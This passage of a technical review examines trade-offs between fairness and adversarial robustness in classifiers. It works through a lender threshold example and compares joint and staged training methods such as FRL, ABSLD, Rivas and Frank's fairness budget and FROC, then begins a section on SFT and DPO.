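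| Threshold chosen for | $\theta$ | Errors, defaulters | Errors, repayers | Gap | All errors | All errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 | 15.9% | 26.8% |
| Accuracy | 1.42 | 7.8% | 21.5% | 13.7 | 14.6% | 23.7% |
| Robust accuracy | 1.74 | 4.1% | 26.4% | 22.3 | 15.3% | 23.0% |

The repayers' scores are more spread out than the defaulters', so the most accurate threshold misclassifies more repayers than defaulters. To even out the errors, the lender lowers the threshold. That moves it towards the crowded middle of the defaulters' scores, where a small shift changes many decisions. The most robust threshold is higher than the most accurate one.

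The theorem covers any two means $\mu_-<\mu_+$, with standard deviations 1 and $K>1$ and attacks of size $\varepsilon$:

$$\mu_-+\varepsilon\;\le\;\theta_{\text{fair}}\;\le\;\theta_{\text{accurate}}\;\le\;\theta_{\text{robust}}\;\le\;\mu_+-\varepsilon,\qquad \theta_{\text{fair}}=\mu_-+\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{K+1}$$

It requires $K$ to be at most the smaller of $\exp\left((\mu_+-\mu_--2\varepsilon)^2/2\right)$ and $(\mu_+-\mu_-)/\varepsilon-1$. In the example, these limits are 7.4 and 5, and $K$ is 2. Under the same conditions, the fair threshold has the highest robust error of the three thresholds. If both kinds of applicant had equally spread scores, all three thresholds would be at the midpoint, so the conflict comes from the difference in spread.

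A moderate penalty is enough to make the penalised model's error rates exactly equal, which happens once $\lambda$ reaches $(K-1)/(K+1)$, or 1/3 here. Smaller penalties move the threshold only part of the way towards the value that equalises them.

Tran and colleagues attribute the result to the average distance between the data and the boundary, which they prove is smallest for the fair threshold. In the example, the average distances differ only slightly (1.75, 1.78 and 1.84). The average also includes misclassified applicants, whose distance from the threshold doesn't make the classifier more robust. The error rates under attack measure robustness more directly.

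### What happened in image classifiers

Tran and colleagues tested the theory on neural networks using UTKFace (more than 20,000 photographs of faces), CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images. The groups they compared were again the labels the models predicted. On UTKFace, for example, one model had to predict people's ethnicity and be equally accurate for each ethnicity. The results may not carry over to a lender's model, which predicts repayment rather than the group a person belongs to, such as their sex.

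On the ethnicity task, they attacked the models with a single gradient step from a random starting point. The share of images on which the attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one was up to 9% larger for fair models than for ordinary ones. Fair models also made more mistakes on unaltered images, so their robust error, which includes both kinds of failure, was higher too. They saw the same trend with other networks and with a second fairness method that concentrates on the groups with the highest loss.

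They also report that fairness sharply reduced the distance to the boundary. For neural networks, they instead measured the difference between the model's two highest output probabilities. This difference reflects how confident the model is, and a less confident model isn't always easier to fool.

One experiment trained for both goals at once, using a method similar to Xu and colleagues' Fair Robust Learning. The objective combined the ordinary loss, the loss on PGD examples and the fairness penalty. A larger fairness weight narrowed the gap between groups. Training against stronger attacks made the model more robust at every fairness weight tested, but it also caused many more errors on unaltered images. The experiment had no staged version for comparison.

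To soften the conflict, Tran and colleagues propose a different loss, the *ramp loss*:

$$\ell_{\text{ramp}}(m)=\min\left(1,\max(0,\,1-m)\right)$$

The margin $m$ is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one, and its size grows with distance from the boundary. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a mistake with a margin of −5 has a loss of 5.0 and one with a margin of −1 has a loss of 1.3. Under the ramp loss, both have a loss of 1, so a few extreme mistakes in one group can't move the boundary far. Fair models trained with the ramp loss were both fairer and more robust than those trained with the logarithmic loss in the great majority of tests.

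The ramp loss can't remove the conflict in the lender example, because those thresholds come from counting errors, and every error already counts the same. But it can prevent the extra movement that an unbounded loss causes. Yao and colleagues recommended limiting the influence of extreme scores for a similar reason.

### How adversarial training widens gaps

The lender example also shows the conflict in the other direction, since stronger protection against the attacker widens the gap in error rates. The gap is 14 points at the most accurate threshold and 22 points at the most robust one. If the attacker could shift scores by only 0.25, the most robust threshold would be 1.57 and the gap 18 points.

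Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, measured gaps in accuracy between groups on CIFAR-10, where the groups are the image classes and each has the same number of images. Accuracy on the worst class was about 9 points below average with ordinary training and about 30 points below with adversarial training.

They then tried to close the gaps by reweighting the classes. After each pass through the data, they raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy by 0.05 and lowered the others by the same amount. The table shows approximate results before and after this change:

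| Training and test | Average accuracy | Worst class, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered images | 92.9% → 91.1% | −9 → −3 points |
| Adversarial, unaltered images | 78.9% → 75.0% | −30 → −10 points |
| Adversarial, under attack | 48.8% → 40.2% | −30 → −15 points |

Improving fairness lowered average accuracy much more under attack than in ordinary training. Robust accuracy on cats, the most vulnerable class, rose by about 7 points, while the average over all ten classes fell by 8.6. The other nine classes must therefore have lost about 10 points on average. A developer who cares only about the worst class might accept this, but few others would.

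Benz and colleagues think the gaps come mainly from the data. Different networks were least accurate on much the same classes, and changing the optimiser or the learning rate schedule made little difference. The networks often confused cats with dogs, which look alike. If some classes are harder to tell apart, changing the order of training won't make them easier.

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, also used labels as groups and varied the size of the changes the attacker could make during training. Larger changes produced models with higher average robust accuracy but larger differences between classes, as the lender example would suggest. They proposed adding the variance between classes to the training loss, which eased the trade-off. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) cites six papers on the problem from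 2021 to 2024.

### Are some groups of people easier to attack?

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, looked at protected groups as well as labels. They measure the share of a group's correctly classified examples that lie further than a given distance from the decision boundary. They illustrate this with two classifiers that are both 100% accurate. An attacker can change the classification of 70% of the first group and 30% of the second with one classifier, but 30% of each group with the other. Comparing the groups' accuracy would miss this difference.

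Age predictions for Black people were easier to change than those for others in all five of the common networks trained on the UTKFace photographs, and predictions for Asian people were harder to change. On Adience, another face dataset, there was hardly any difference between men and women in how easily predictions could be changed.

These measurements are approximate, because nobody can calculate the exact distance to a neural network's boundary. Nanda and colleagues used attacks to find an upper limit on the distance and a smoothing method to find a lower limit. They checked both methods against exact distances in a simpler model, for 151 groups defined by label, race or gender. The attacks correctly showed whether a group was more or less robust than the rest for 125 of them, and the smoothing method did so for 101.

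Tran and colleagues cite this study as evidence that adversarial training can harm protected groups, but the networks it tested had only ordinary training. It shows that vulnerability can differ by race in models that weren't trained to be robust, but not whether adversarial training would widen or narrow the difference.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that the earlier stage of staged training can introduce differences between groups that persist through fine-tuning. The five networks in the study had first learned to classify everyday objects, and they showed such differences after a single pass through the face photographs. A network trained from scratch showed almost none at that point, because its predictions were still guesses. The researchers also reduced the differences by adding a penalty for them to the training objective, so they are not simply a fixed property of the data.

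### When robustness and fairness support each other

Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, consider an attacker who tries to make a model unfair across protected groups. In their opening example, small changes to the inputs widen the gap between a classifier's true-positive rates for younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86. Chai, Jang and colleagues, in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, later repeated the warning that a model can look fair until somebody perturbs its inputs.

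An attack on demographic parity raises the scores of the group with the higher average and lowers those of the other group. An attack on accuracy lowers the scores of people who would repay and raises those of people who would default. If men have the higher average score, the two attacks compare as follows:

| Applicants | Attack on accuracy | Attack on parity |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would repay | lowers scores | raises scores |
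| Men who would default | raises scores | raises scores |
| Women who would repay | lowers scores | lowers scores |
| Women who would default | raises scores | lowers scores |

The two attacks push in the same direction for men who would default and women who would repay, so for these applicants, training against one also trains against the other. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, of whom 60 men and 40 women would repay, the attacks push in the same direction for 80 people and in opposite directions for the other 120.

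For the rest, Chai and Wang rely on similarity between people. Take a man who would repay and whom the model approves. Their theorem limits how much an attack on accuracy can change his score, $F(\text{man})$:

$$F(\text{man})\;\le\;\min_{\text{woman}}\left[\xi(\text{woman})+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{n}\,\alpha\,\kappa\,d_t(\text{man},\text{woman})\right]$$

The minimum is over women who would repay and whom the model approves. $\xi$ is how much an attack on parity can change such a woman's score. The attack takes $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, the input has $n$ features, and $d_t$ is the distance between the two people's features at step $t$. The constant $\kappa$ limits how quickly the slopes of the model's score can change as the input changes.

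In the proof, one attack step changes a score by roughly $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. The man's sum can exceed the woman's by at most $\sqrt{n}\,\kappa$ times the distance between them. Attacks on parity and attacks on accuracy are the same for the woman, so training that protects her from attacks on parity also limits the damage that an attack on accuracy can do to the man. A similar argument shows that robust accuracy contributes to robust fairness.

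This does not guarantee that training for one kind of robustness improves the other. The proof ignores the model's curvature within each step, and reducing the upper limit on the damage does not ensure that the damage itself falls. The limit is also of little use unless the man has a close female counterpart. With 14 features, ten steps of 0.01 and $\kappa=1$, a counterpart at a distance of 0.1 adds 0.04 to the limit. With 10,000 features and a distance of 1, the added term is 10, which makes the limit useless for scores between 0 and 1.

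Chai and Wang's experiments support the claim more directly. Attacks on parity sharply widened the parity gaps of ordinarily trained models, even those that had been fair beforehand. Adversarial training against attacks on accuracy slowed this widening, and combining it with a fairness method slowed it further. A model trained against attacks on parity also kept its accuracy better under attacks on accuracy.

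They combined adversarial training with fairness in three ways. The joint version adds a fairness constraint to adversarial training, as Rivas and Frank do with their fairness budget. One staged version corrects biased labels before adversarial training, and the other adjusts the trained model's decisions afterwards. The table gives the demographic parity difference without an attack and under an attack on parity of size 0.1:

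| Data (protected attribute) | Attack size in training | Labels first | Joint | Decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdultCensus (race) | 0.2 | .050 → .066 | .050 → .056 | .050 → .063 |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.005 | .070 → .396 | .133 → .572 | .050 → .356 |
| German credit (sex) | 0.01 | .060 → .170 | .120 → .170 | .020 → .140 |
| CelebA (age) | 0.1 | .050 → .160 | .070 → .114 | .040 → .130 |

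Under attack, the joint version had the smallest parity gap on AdultCensus and CelebA, and adjusting decisions afterwards had the smallest on the other two datasets. The CelebA figure of .114 may be a misprint, because every other figure for that dataset is a whole number of hundredths. Accuracy differed by at most three points between the versions. The comparison slightly disadvantages the joint version, because its constraint targets equalized odds instead of parity. On COMPAS, however, the joint version also had the largest equalized odds gap under attack.

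None of the versions protected well against attacks on COMPAS, probably because training covered only much smaller ones. After the attack of size 0.1, the model with corrected labels predicted that no white defendant would reoffend. It made that prediction for 60% of the Black defendants who did reoffend and 44% of those who did not.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

Cresswell lists ways that fairness can harm robustness and that robustness can harm fairness, but he deliberately focuses on negative interactions in his review. The theorems by Tran and colleagues and by Chai and Wang can both be true because they concern different groups and different properties.

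Chai and Wang compare people who have the same label but belong to different groups. In Tran and colleagues' theory, the label is the group, so no such people exist and the first theorem doesn't apply. When the labels are the groups, moving a single threshold also necessarily helps one group at the other's expense. Protected groups don't have to conflict this way. If men and women had the same repayment rate and the same distribution of scores, every threshold would give both groups equal error rates, and the lender could choose the most robust one without losing fairness.

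The other difference is that Tran and colleagues measure how large the gap is on unaltered inputs, while Chai and Wang's theory is about how much an attack can change it. The lender example can show both, if the attacker now shifts all the scores in whichever direction widens the gap between defaulters and repayers most:

| Threshold chosen for | Gap before | Gap after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
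| Equal error rates | 0 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Accuracy | 13.7 | 26.7 | 13.0 |
| Robust accuracy | 22.3 | 33.9 | 11.6 |

The gap changes least under attack at the most robust threshold, which fits Chai and Wang's claim. That threshold also has the largest gap, both before and after the attack, which fits the claim by Tran and colleagues. A developer who reports only how much the gap grows under attack could make the least fair model look best.

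### What a conflict means for the order of training

When fairness and robustness conflict, the conflict limits both joint and staged training. In the lender example, every threshold between 1.00 and 1.74 is Pareto-optimal, so changing it to reduce either the gap on unaltered inputs or the robust error increases the other. At 1.20, the gap is 7 points and the robust error is 25%.

Joint and staged training can both give the lender the same model, with a threshold of 1.20. Joint training would reach it with suitable weights. A staged pipeline could first find the most robust threshold, 1.74, and then lower it until the gap is 7 points. If the second stage ignored the first goal, as in the earlier one-parameter example, the threshold would end up at 1.00 or 1.74, depending on which goal came second.

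More informative data, such as a second measurement that better separates defaulters from repayers, could improve the trade-off itself, and both methods would benefit. Tran and colleagues, Benz and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues did not compare the two methods, so the conflicts they found are not evidence for either.

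## What do methods that train for fairness and adversarial robustness together achieve?

Joint methods can make robust models considerably fairer, though they usually lower accuracy by a few points. On photographs, they have raised robust accuracy on the worst class from about 17% to about 30%. On census data, they have halved the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions. It is mostly unknown whether staged training could have done the same, because only one of the four main studies described here compares the two approaches. In some of that study's tests, a staged pipeline was fairer.

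### Protecting the weakest class

Xu and colleagues proposed an early joint method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), after noticing that adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images most, and improves robustness least, for the hardest classes. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the error on unaltered images by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 for automobiles, while it reduced the error under attack by 17.3 points for cats and 65.7 for automobiles.

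Their method starts by splitting each class's robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bndy}}$$

A class's robust error is the sum of two parts. The *natural error* $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of images that the model gets wrong without any attack. The *boundary error* $R_{\text{bndy}}$ is the share that it gets right without an attack but wrong under one, because they lie close to the decision boundary. For cats, the natural error is 34.8% and the boundary error is 47.9%, for a robust error of 82.7%. For automobiles, the two parts are 6.1% and 28.2%. Giving a class's robust error more weight acts on both parts at once, whereas splitting it lets a developer treat them separately.

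FRL minimises the average of both errors, subject to two limits for every class $i$:

$$R_{\text{nat},i}-R_{\text{nat}}\le\tau_1,\qquad R_{\text{bndy},i}-R_{\text{bndy}}\le\tau_2$$

The limits $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are 5 or 7 percentage points. During training, the procedure repeatedly measures each class's errors on held-out images. If a class exceeds the limit for one kind of error, the procedure gives that kind of error more weight for that class.

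Reweighting worked for natural errors but not for boundary errors. When Xu and colleagues gave the boundary errors on deer up to 4.5 times the normal weight, the boundary error on deer fell but the natural error rose. They therefore also trained vulnerable classes against larger image changes than the other classes. The test attack can shift each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels, while training can use shifts of up to 16 levels for a vulnerable class. For deer, this reduced the boundary error without raising the natural error.

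The table gives errors on CIFAR-10 in percent, with limits of 5 points. "Simple reweighting" is an older fairness method that gives more weight to the class with the highest robust error.

| Method | Natural, average | Natural, worst class | Boundary, average | Boundary, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 15.5 | 33.8 | 40.9 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
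| Simple reweighting | 19.2 | 28.3 | 39.2 | 53.7 | 58.2 | 80.1 |
| FRL, reweighting | 16.0 | 22.5 | 41.6 | 54.2 | 57.6 | 73.3 |
| FRL, larger changes | 16.9 | 24.9 | 35.0 | 50.6 | 51.9 | 75.5 |
| FRL, both tools | 17.0 | 26.8 | 35.7 | 44.5 | 52.7 | 69.5 |

With both tools, the worst class's robust error fell by 13 points and the average robust error by almost 4, while the average natural error rose by 1.5. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, all three errors fell. But no version met its own limits on the CIFAR-10 test images. With both tools, the worst natural error was still 9.8 points above the average, and the worst boundary error was 8.8 points above.

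This is a much better tradeoff than the one Benz and colleagues found, where reweighting the classes lowered average robust accuracy by 8.6 points. Part of the gain in the averages may come from extra training, because FRL continues training a finished PGD-trained model.

That starting point also makes FRL partly a staged method, and *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) describes it as fine-tuning. The first stage trains for robustness alone and the second for both goals. The second stage keeps the robustness term in its loss, which protects the robustness gained in the first. Xu and colleagues did not try joint training from scratch, or a second stage that trains for fairness alone, so their results don't show which order works best.

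### Class-wise methods since then

Later methods mostly refine the same tools. WAT focuses training on the class with the highest robust loss, CFA adjusts the attack for each class, and DAFA adjusts weights and attack sizes to trade robustness between similar classes.

Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD) changes the labels instead. A large, adversarially trained teacher network gives probabilities for each image, such as 73% cat and 27% dog, and a smaller student network learns to match them on both unaltered and adversarial images. Dividing the teacher's scores by a *temperature* before converting them to probabilities makes the labels sharper or softer. With scores of 2 for cat and 1 for dog, the label is 73% cat at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2.

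Sharper labels make the student learn a class harder. After each pass through the data, ABSLD therefore lowers the temperature for classes on which the student does badly:

$$T_k\leftarrow T_k-0.1\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}$$

$T_k$ is the temperature for class $k$, $R_k$ is the student's loss on that class, and $\bar R$ is the average loss over classes. The temperature of the class whose loss is furthest from the average changes by 0.1, and the other temperatures change by proportionally less. All temperatures stay within limits, usually 0.5 and 5.

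*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* first tested sharper labels for hard classes and softer labels for easy ones, using fixed labels and no teacher model. Robust accuracy rose from 24.2% to 30.2% on one of the two hardest classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the other, while the average stayed at about 52%.

The table shows some of the eleven robust training methods in the full comparison. It gives their robust accuracy, in percent, against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Because CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, its "worst" column gives the average for the worst ten. RSLAD, the distillation method that ABSLD extends, is not designed to improve fairness.

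| Method | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, worst class | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.4 | 16.8 | 21.8 | 2.3 |
| FRL | 46.5 | 28.1 | 21.1 | 2.8 |
| WAT | 46.0 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 3.8 |
| DAFA | 48.1 | 29.0 | 25.2 | 4.0 |
| CFA | 50.4 | 26.7 | 25.8 | 4.9 |
| RSLAD | 51.3 | 25.5 | 26.5 | 3.7 |
| ABSLD | 50.3 | 31.0 | 25.4 | 5.6 |

FRL does well here on CIFAR-10, scoring 11 points higher than PGD training on the worst class with the same average. ABSLD has the best worst-class result on both datasets, but it benefits from a strong teacher, which FRL, WAT, DAFA and CFA lack. The fairest comparison is with RSLAD, and it suggests that changing the temperatures adds 5.5 points on the worst class of CIFAR-10 and lowers the average by one point. ABSLD's lead over WAT on the worst class is 1.5 points, or 15 of the 1,000 test images in that class,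 so it could be due to chance.

Progress on the worst class has been modest since 2021. The best method still misclassifies more than two thirds of that class's images under attack, and on CIFAR-100 the worst ten classes remain almost unprotected.

*FERD* (2025) extends class-wise fairness to distillation done without the original training data. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) divides CIFAR-10 into five easy and five hard classes and reports that its method made the model more robust on both halves. Because the result for the hard half is an average over five classes, the model could still be very weak on one of them.

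*GF-Score* examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 models that other researchers had trained. It scores each class by a guaranteed lower limit on how much an attacker must change an average image to alter the prediction. Cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other four, which supports Benz and colleagues' view that the gaps between classes come mainly from the data.

It also concludes that more robust models tend to be less fair, because the difference between their best and worst classes is larger. That conclusion depends on the measure of fairness. The model with the largest difference, 0.43, had an average score of 0.49, while the model with the smallest, 0.11, had an average of 0.11. Relative to its average, the first model's difference was smaller. Its weakest class also scored 0.22, compared with 0.05 for the other model's weakest class, so a developer who wanted to protect every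 class would choose the first model.

### A fairness budget for men and women

Unlike the methods above, Rivas and Frank's method addresses gaps between groups of people, by adding a limit on the demographic parity gap to PGD training. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with 64 hidden units on AdultCensus. They used a person's sex only to measure and limit the gap, not as a model input. The attacks could change six numerical fields, such as age and working hours, but not categories such as occupation.

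In each training step, the model minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda g+\frac{\mu}{2}\max(g,0)^2,\qquad g=(\bar p_m-\bar p_w)^2-\tau$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on adversarial examples, $\bar p_m$ and $\bar p_w$ are the average scores of men and women under attack, and $\tau$ is the budget. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0 and adjusts after each pass as described earlier. The last term is a penalty that applies only while the model is over budget. Its weight $\mu$ starts at 1 and doubles after any pass that leaves the excess above a quarter of its previous value.

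Suppose $\tau=0.015$ and the average scores differ by 0.20 after the first pass. The squared difference exceeds $\tau$ by 0.04 − 0.015 = 0.025, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.025. If the difference is 0.18 after the second pass, the excess is 0.0174 and $\lambda$ rises to 0.0424. The excess has fallen by less than three quarters, so $\mu$ doubles to 2. $\lambda$ grows slowly, but ten doublings would raise $\mu$ to 1,024, so the penalty can soon dominate if the squared difference stays well above $\tau$.

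Rivas and Frank tried five budgets from 0.005 to 0.025 and repeated everything with three random seeds, each with its own split of the data. From the versions in each run that stayed within the budget, they kept the one with the lowest adversarial loss on validation data. All 30 runs produced at least one version within the budget.

The table shows the results under an attack of strength 0.3, with $\tau=0.015$ for the joint method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high-income and low-income people, so a model that always makes the same prediction scores 50%. The parity gap is in percentage points.

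| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 64.1% | 23.9 |
| | PGD only | 71.9% | 19.2 |
| | PGD with budget | 67.3% | 9.2 |
| Neural network | Ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 |
| | PGD only | 74.2% | 18.9 |
| | PGD with budget | 71.1% | 9.6 |

Compared with PGD training alone, the budget reduced the parity gap by 52.2% for logistic regression and 49.2% for the network. It also lowered balanced accuracy by 4.59 and 3.11 points, respectively. The models were still 3.18 and 8.34 points more accurate under attack than those with ordinary training.

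PGD training alone hardly changed the gap on unaltered data, which stayed between 18 and 19 points. But it prevented 85.7% and 89.5% of the widening that an attack caused in the ordinary models. This fits Chai and Wang's claim that adversarial training limits how much an attack can change a gap. It also shows that a developer who wants a smaller gap on unaltered data has to train for that too.

Tighter budgets reduce accuracy more. For logistic regression, reducing $\tau$ from 0.025 to 0.005 cut the parity gap under attack from 15.4 points to 0.3, but balanced accuracy fell from 70.7% to 59.0%. That is below the 64.1% reached with ordinary training, so the tightest budget erased the gain from adversarial training. The network's gap fell from 14.8 points to 2.9, and its balanced accuracy fell from 73.1% to 67.0%.

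The budget limits differences in average scores, not in final decisions, but in practice it also roughly capped the parity gap. Under this attack, the average parity gap was below the largest score difference the budget allowed for all five budgets and both models.

Rivas and Frank did not run ordinary training with a fairness constraint or PGD training with a fixed fairness weight, so they do not claim that their method is better than either. They also did not run a staged pipeline, such as one that sets separate thresholds for men and women on the PGD-trained model. Those thresholds could nearly close the parity gap, but the lender or employer would need to know each person's sex when deciding, which Rivas and Frank's set-up does not allow.

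One of their side experiments bears on staging: they generated adversarial examples once, against an ordinary model, and added them to the training data instead of generating new attacks throughout training. Under an attack of strength 0.3 on the new model, balanced accuracy was 29.6% for logistic regression and 4.5% for the network, far worse than guessing. At least in this simple form, preparing the data for robustness in advance is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training.

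### How closing one gap opened another

As the parity gap narrowed, the equal-opportunity gap changed direction. With PGD training alone, the model correctly identified a larger share of high-income men than of high-income women, but with a tight parity budget it identified a larger share of the women.

Rivas and Frank give an exact condition for this reversal. Let $e$ be the men's true-positive rate minus the women's before the budget applies, and suppose it is positive. Let $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_1$ be the changes in the men's and women's rates. The new gap is $e+\Delta_0-\Delta_1$, so it becomes negative exactly when

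$$\Delta_1-\Delta_0>e$$

In the lender's original model, the rates were 90% for men and 75% for women, so $e$ is 15 points. If a parity requirement lowers the men's rate by 10 points and raises the women's by 10, the relative shift is 20 points and the women's rate ends up 5 points above the men's.

These are the measured changes on unaltered data with $\tau=0.015$, in percentage points:

| Model | Gap before, $e$ | Men, $\Delta_0$ | Women, $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_1-\Delta_0$ | Gap after |
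|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 17.3 | −15.8 | +4.5 | 20.3 | −3.0 |
| Neural network | 8.7 | −11.2 | +6.2 | 17.4 | −8.7 |

The condition is simple arithmetic, so the data could not have contradicted it, but it is useful for identifying which rates a developer needs to check. In this case, those rates show that most of the change came from treating men worse. For logistic regression, the share of men who received a positive prediction fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women who did rose by only 1.0. The drop for men accounts for about 90% of the reduction in the parity gap for logistic regression and 78% for the network.

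The gap after training varied by about 5 points between seeds, so the budget at which it reverses is uncertain. It changed sign as the budget tightened in 18 of the 24 combinations of model, seed and attack strength. The direction is clear at the tightest budget, where the gaps under attack were −19.9 and −22.5 points. PGD training alone had gaps of 16.1 and 9.9 points in the men's favour under the same attack, so the strictest parity requirement reversed the equal-opportunity gap and made it larger.

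FR-Train's parity training had a similar side effect on the same dataset. The developer has to decide which kind of fairness matters before comparing joint and staged training, because a method can do better on one kind and worse on the other.

### Testing joint training against staged pipelines

Several researchers, including Buselli (2025) in *No Metric Is an Island*, argue that the benefits of separate remedies for fairness and robustness don't simply combine. Buselli develops a joint framework for cases where disadvantaged groups are easier to attack. *Towards Fair and Robust Classification* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tests the claim and introduces two methods, both called FROC, that aim for a small demographic parity difference and high robust accuracy.

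During training, FROC-IN minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss, the loss on adversarial examples and the difference between the groups' average scores.

FROC-PRE modifies the training data. It trains a stand-in model and estimates how flipping each label would change the parity gap and the accuracy, using an approximation based on the loss's gradients and curvature to avoid retraining the model for every label. It flips the labels with the largest estimated gain in parity for the least loss of accuracy. Then it adds adversarial examples generated against the stand-in model, retrains that model and repeats the process until the model meets both targets. On AdultCensus, it flipped 6.3% of the labels and added adversarial examples amounting to 15.6% of the data. Although these changes come before the final training, FROC-PRE is a joint method because it alternates between the two goals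 as it modifies the data.

Neither version was always better. Against PGD attacks, FROC-IN was usually more accurate at the same levels of fairness and robustness, except on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute. It also did better under very strict robustness targets. FROC-PRE could meet some very strict parity targets, with gaps below 0.005, that FROC-IN could not. But FROC-PRE depends on a stand-in model that resembles the final one. When Sun and colleagues used logistic regression as a stand-in for neural networks, the networks missed at least one target in most settings.

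The reported accuracy losses look small. FROC-IN lost at most 4.2% of accuracy on AdultCensus, and FROC-PRE lost at most 7.5% there and 10.3% on COMPAS. These figures use ordinary accuracy, which makes it easier to achieve fairness and robustness with a small loss. A model that predicts a low income for everybody in AdultCensus is about 75% accurate and has no parity gap, and no attack can change its predictions. FROC-IN's highest robust accuracy there was 83%. Balanced accuracy, which Rivas and Frank used, would have revealed whether a model had moved towards predicting the same outcome for everybody.

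The staged pipelines came in two orders. The robustness-first pipeline added adversarial examples to the data, applied a fairness method to the expanded data and then trained the model. The fairness-first pipeline corrected the data for fairness and then used adversarial training. For the fairness step, both orders used either Reweighing, which changes the weights of the records, or Disparate Impact Remover, which changes attributes other than group membership until their distributions look similar in both groups.

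Without adversarial examples, both fairness methods reduced the parity gap. Adding robustness to the pipeline removed much of that benefit. When robustness came first, the gap returned almost to its level without a fairness method. When fairness came first, the gap also grew, and on COMPAS it kept growing as Sun and colleagues put more weight on robustness. At the same weight on robustness, FROC-IN had a smaller gap than the staged pipelines in most settings.

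The exceptions were on COMPAS, where the fairness-first pipeline with Disparate Impact Remover had a slightly smaller gap than FROC-IN for both race and sex when robustness had a weight of 0.5 or more. The exception for sex matters little because even the original model's gap was only 0.019, compared with 0.152 for race.

Sun and colleagues' experiments support only half of their conclusion that staged training fails because each stage undoes the other. Adding robustness did harm fairness, but with Disparate Impact Remover, robust accuracy hardly changed as fairness changed, in either order. They attribute this to the method leaving the data near the decision boundary unchanged. Fairness methods therefore need not all cause the harm that Tran and colleagues found, where fair training moves the boundary closer to the data.

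Their explanation for the lost fairness is less convincing. They blame bias in the adversarial examples, whose labels had a correlation of up to 0.85 with the protected attribute. But an adversarial example normally keeps the label and sex of the record it came from, so it should be no more biased than the original data. They may have calculated the correlation from the labels that the model predicts under attack instead.

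A simpler explanation is that both fairness methods in these pipelines change only the data, so nothing measures or limits the parity gap once training begins. FROC-IN trains with a fairness term, whose weight the developer can raise if the gap grows. The experiment shows that correcting the data once is not enough, but it doesn't rule out a pipeline that ends with a fairness step. Chai and Wang tested such a pipeline, which adjusted the decisions of an adversarially trained model. Its parity gap under attack was smaller than that of their joint version on two of four datasets.

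The robustness-first pipeline may also have had the weakness that Rivas and Frank observed, since it prepares its adversarial examples before the final training. Sun and colleagues matched the methods by the weight on robustness, not by the robust accuracy each method reached, so a smaller gap could partly reflect a less robust model.

Their measurements during training suggest that the two goals conflict only mildly. They tracked the angle between the gradients of the fairness and robustness terms in FROC-IN. Above 90°, a small step for one goal works against the other; at 90°, it has almost no immediate effect on the other. The angle rose above 90° within the first 20 passes through the data, then stayed between 70° and 110°, in most cases settling near 90°. The early conflict was strongest on AdultCensus, where other fields, such as a person's relationship to the rest of the household,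 reveal much about their sex.

Sun and colleagues don't raise this objection when the data is poisoned. They recommend removing the suspect records first and then applying a fairness method, because the fairness method adds no poisoned records and so can't undo the removal. They did not test this, and their argument doesn't cover cases where the removal also takes out records the fairness method needs.

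## What do joint and sequential training achieve with other pairs of goals?

With other pairs of goals, joint training usually balances the two better, while sequential training often does best on whichever goal comes last. Sometimes the second stage also improves performance on the first goal. Some of these studies use much larger models than the fairness experiments, and a few train both approaches on closely matched data.

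### Imitating answers and learning preferences

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in two steps. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains it to reproduce sample answers, by raising the probability the model gives to them. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. A common method for this second step is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which minimises

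$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen earlier copy, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start, the model and the frozen copy give the same probabilities, and the loss is 0.69. If the model then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.51 with $\beta=0.3$.

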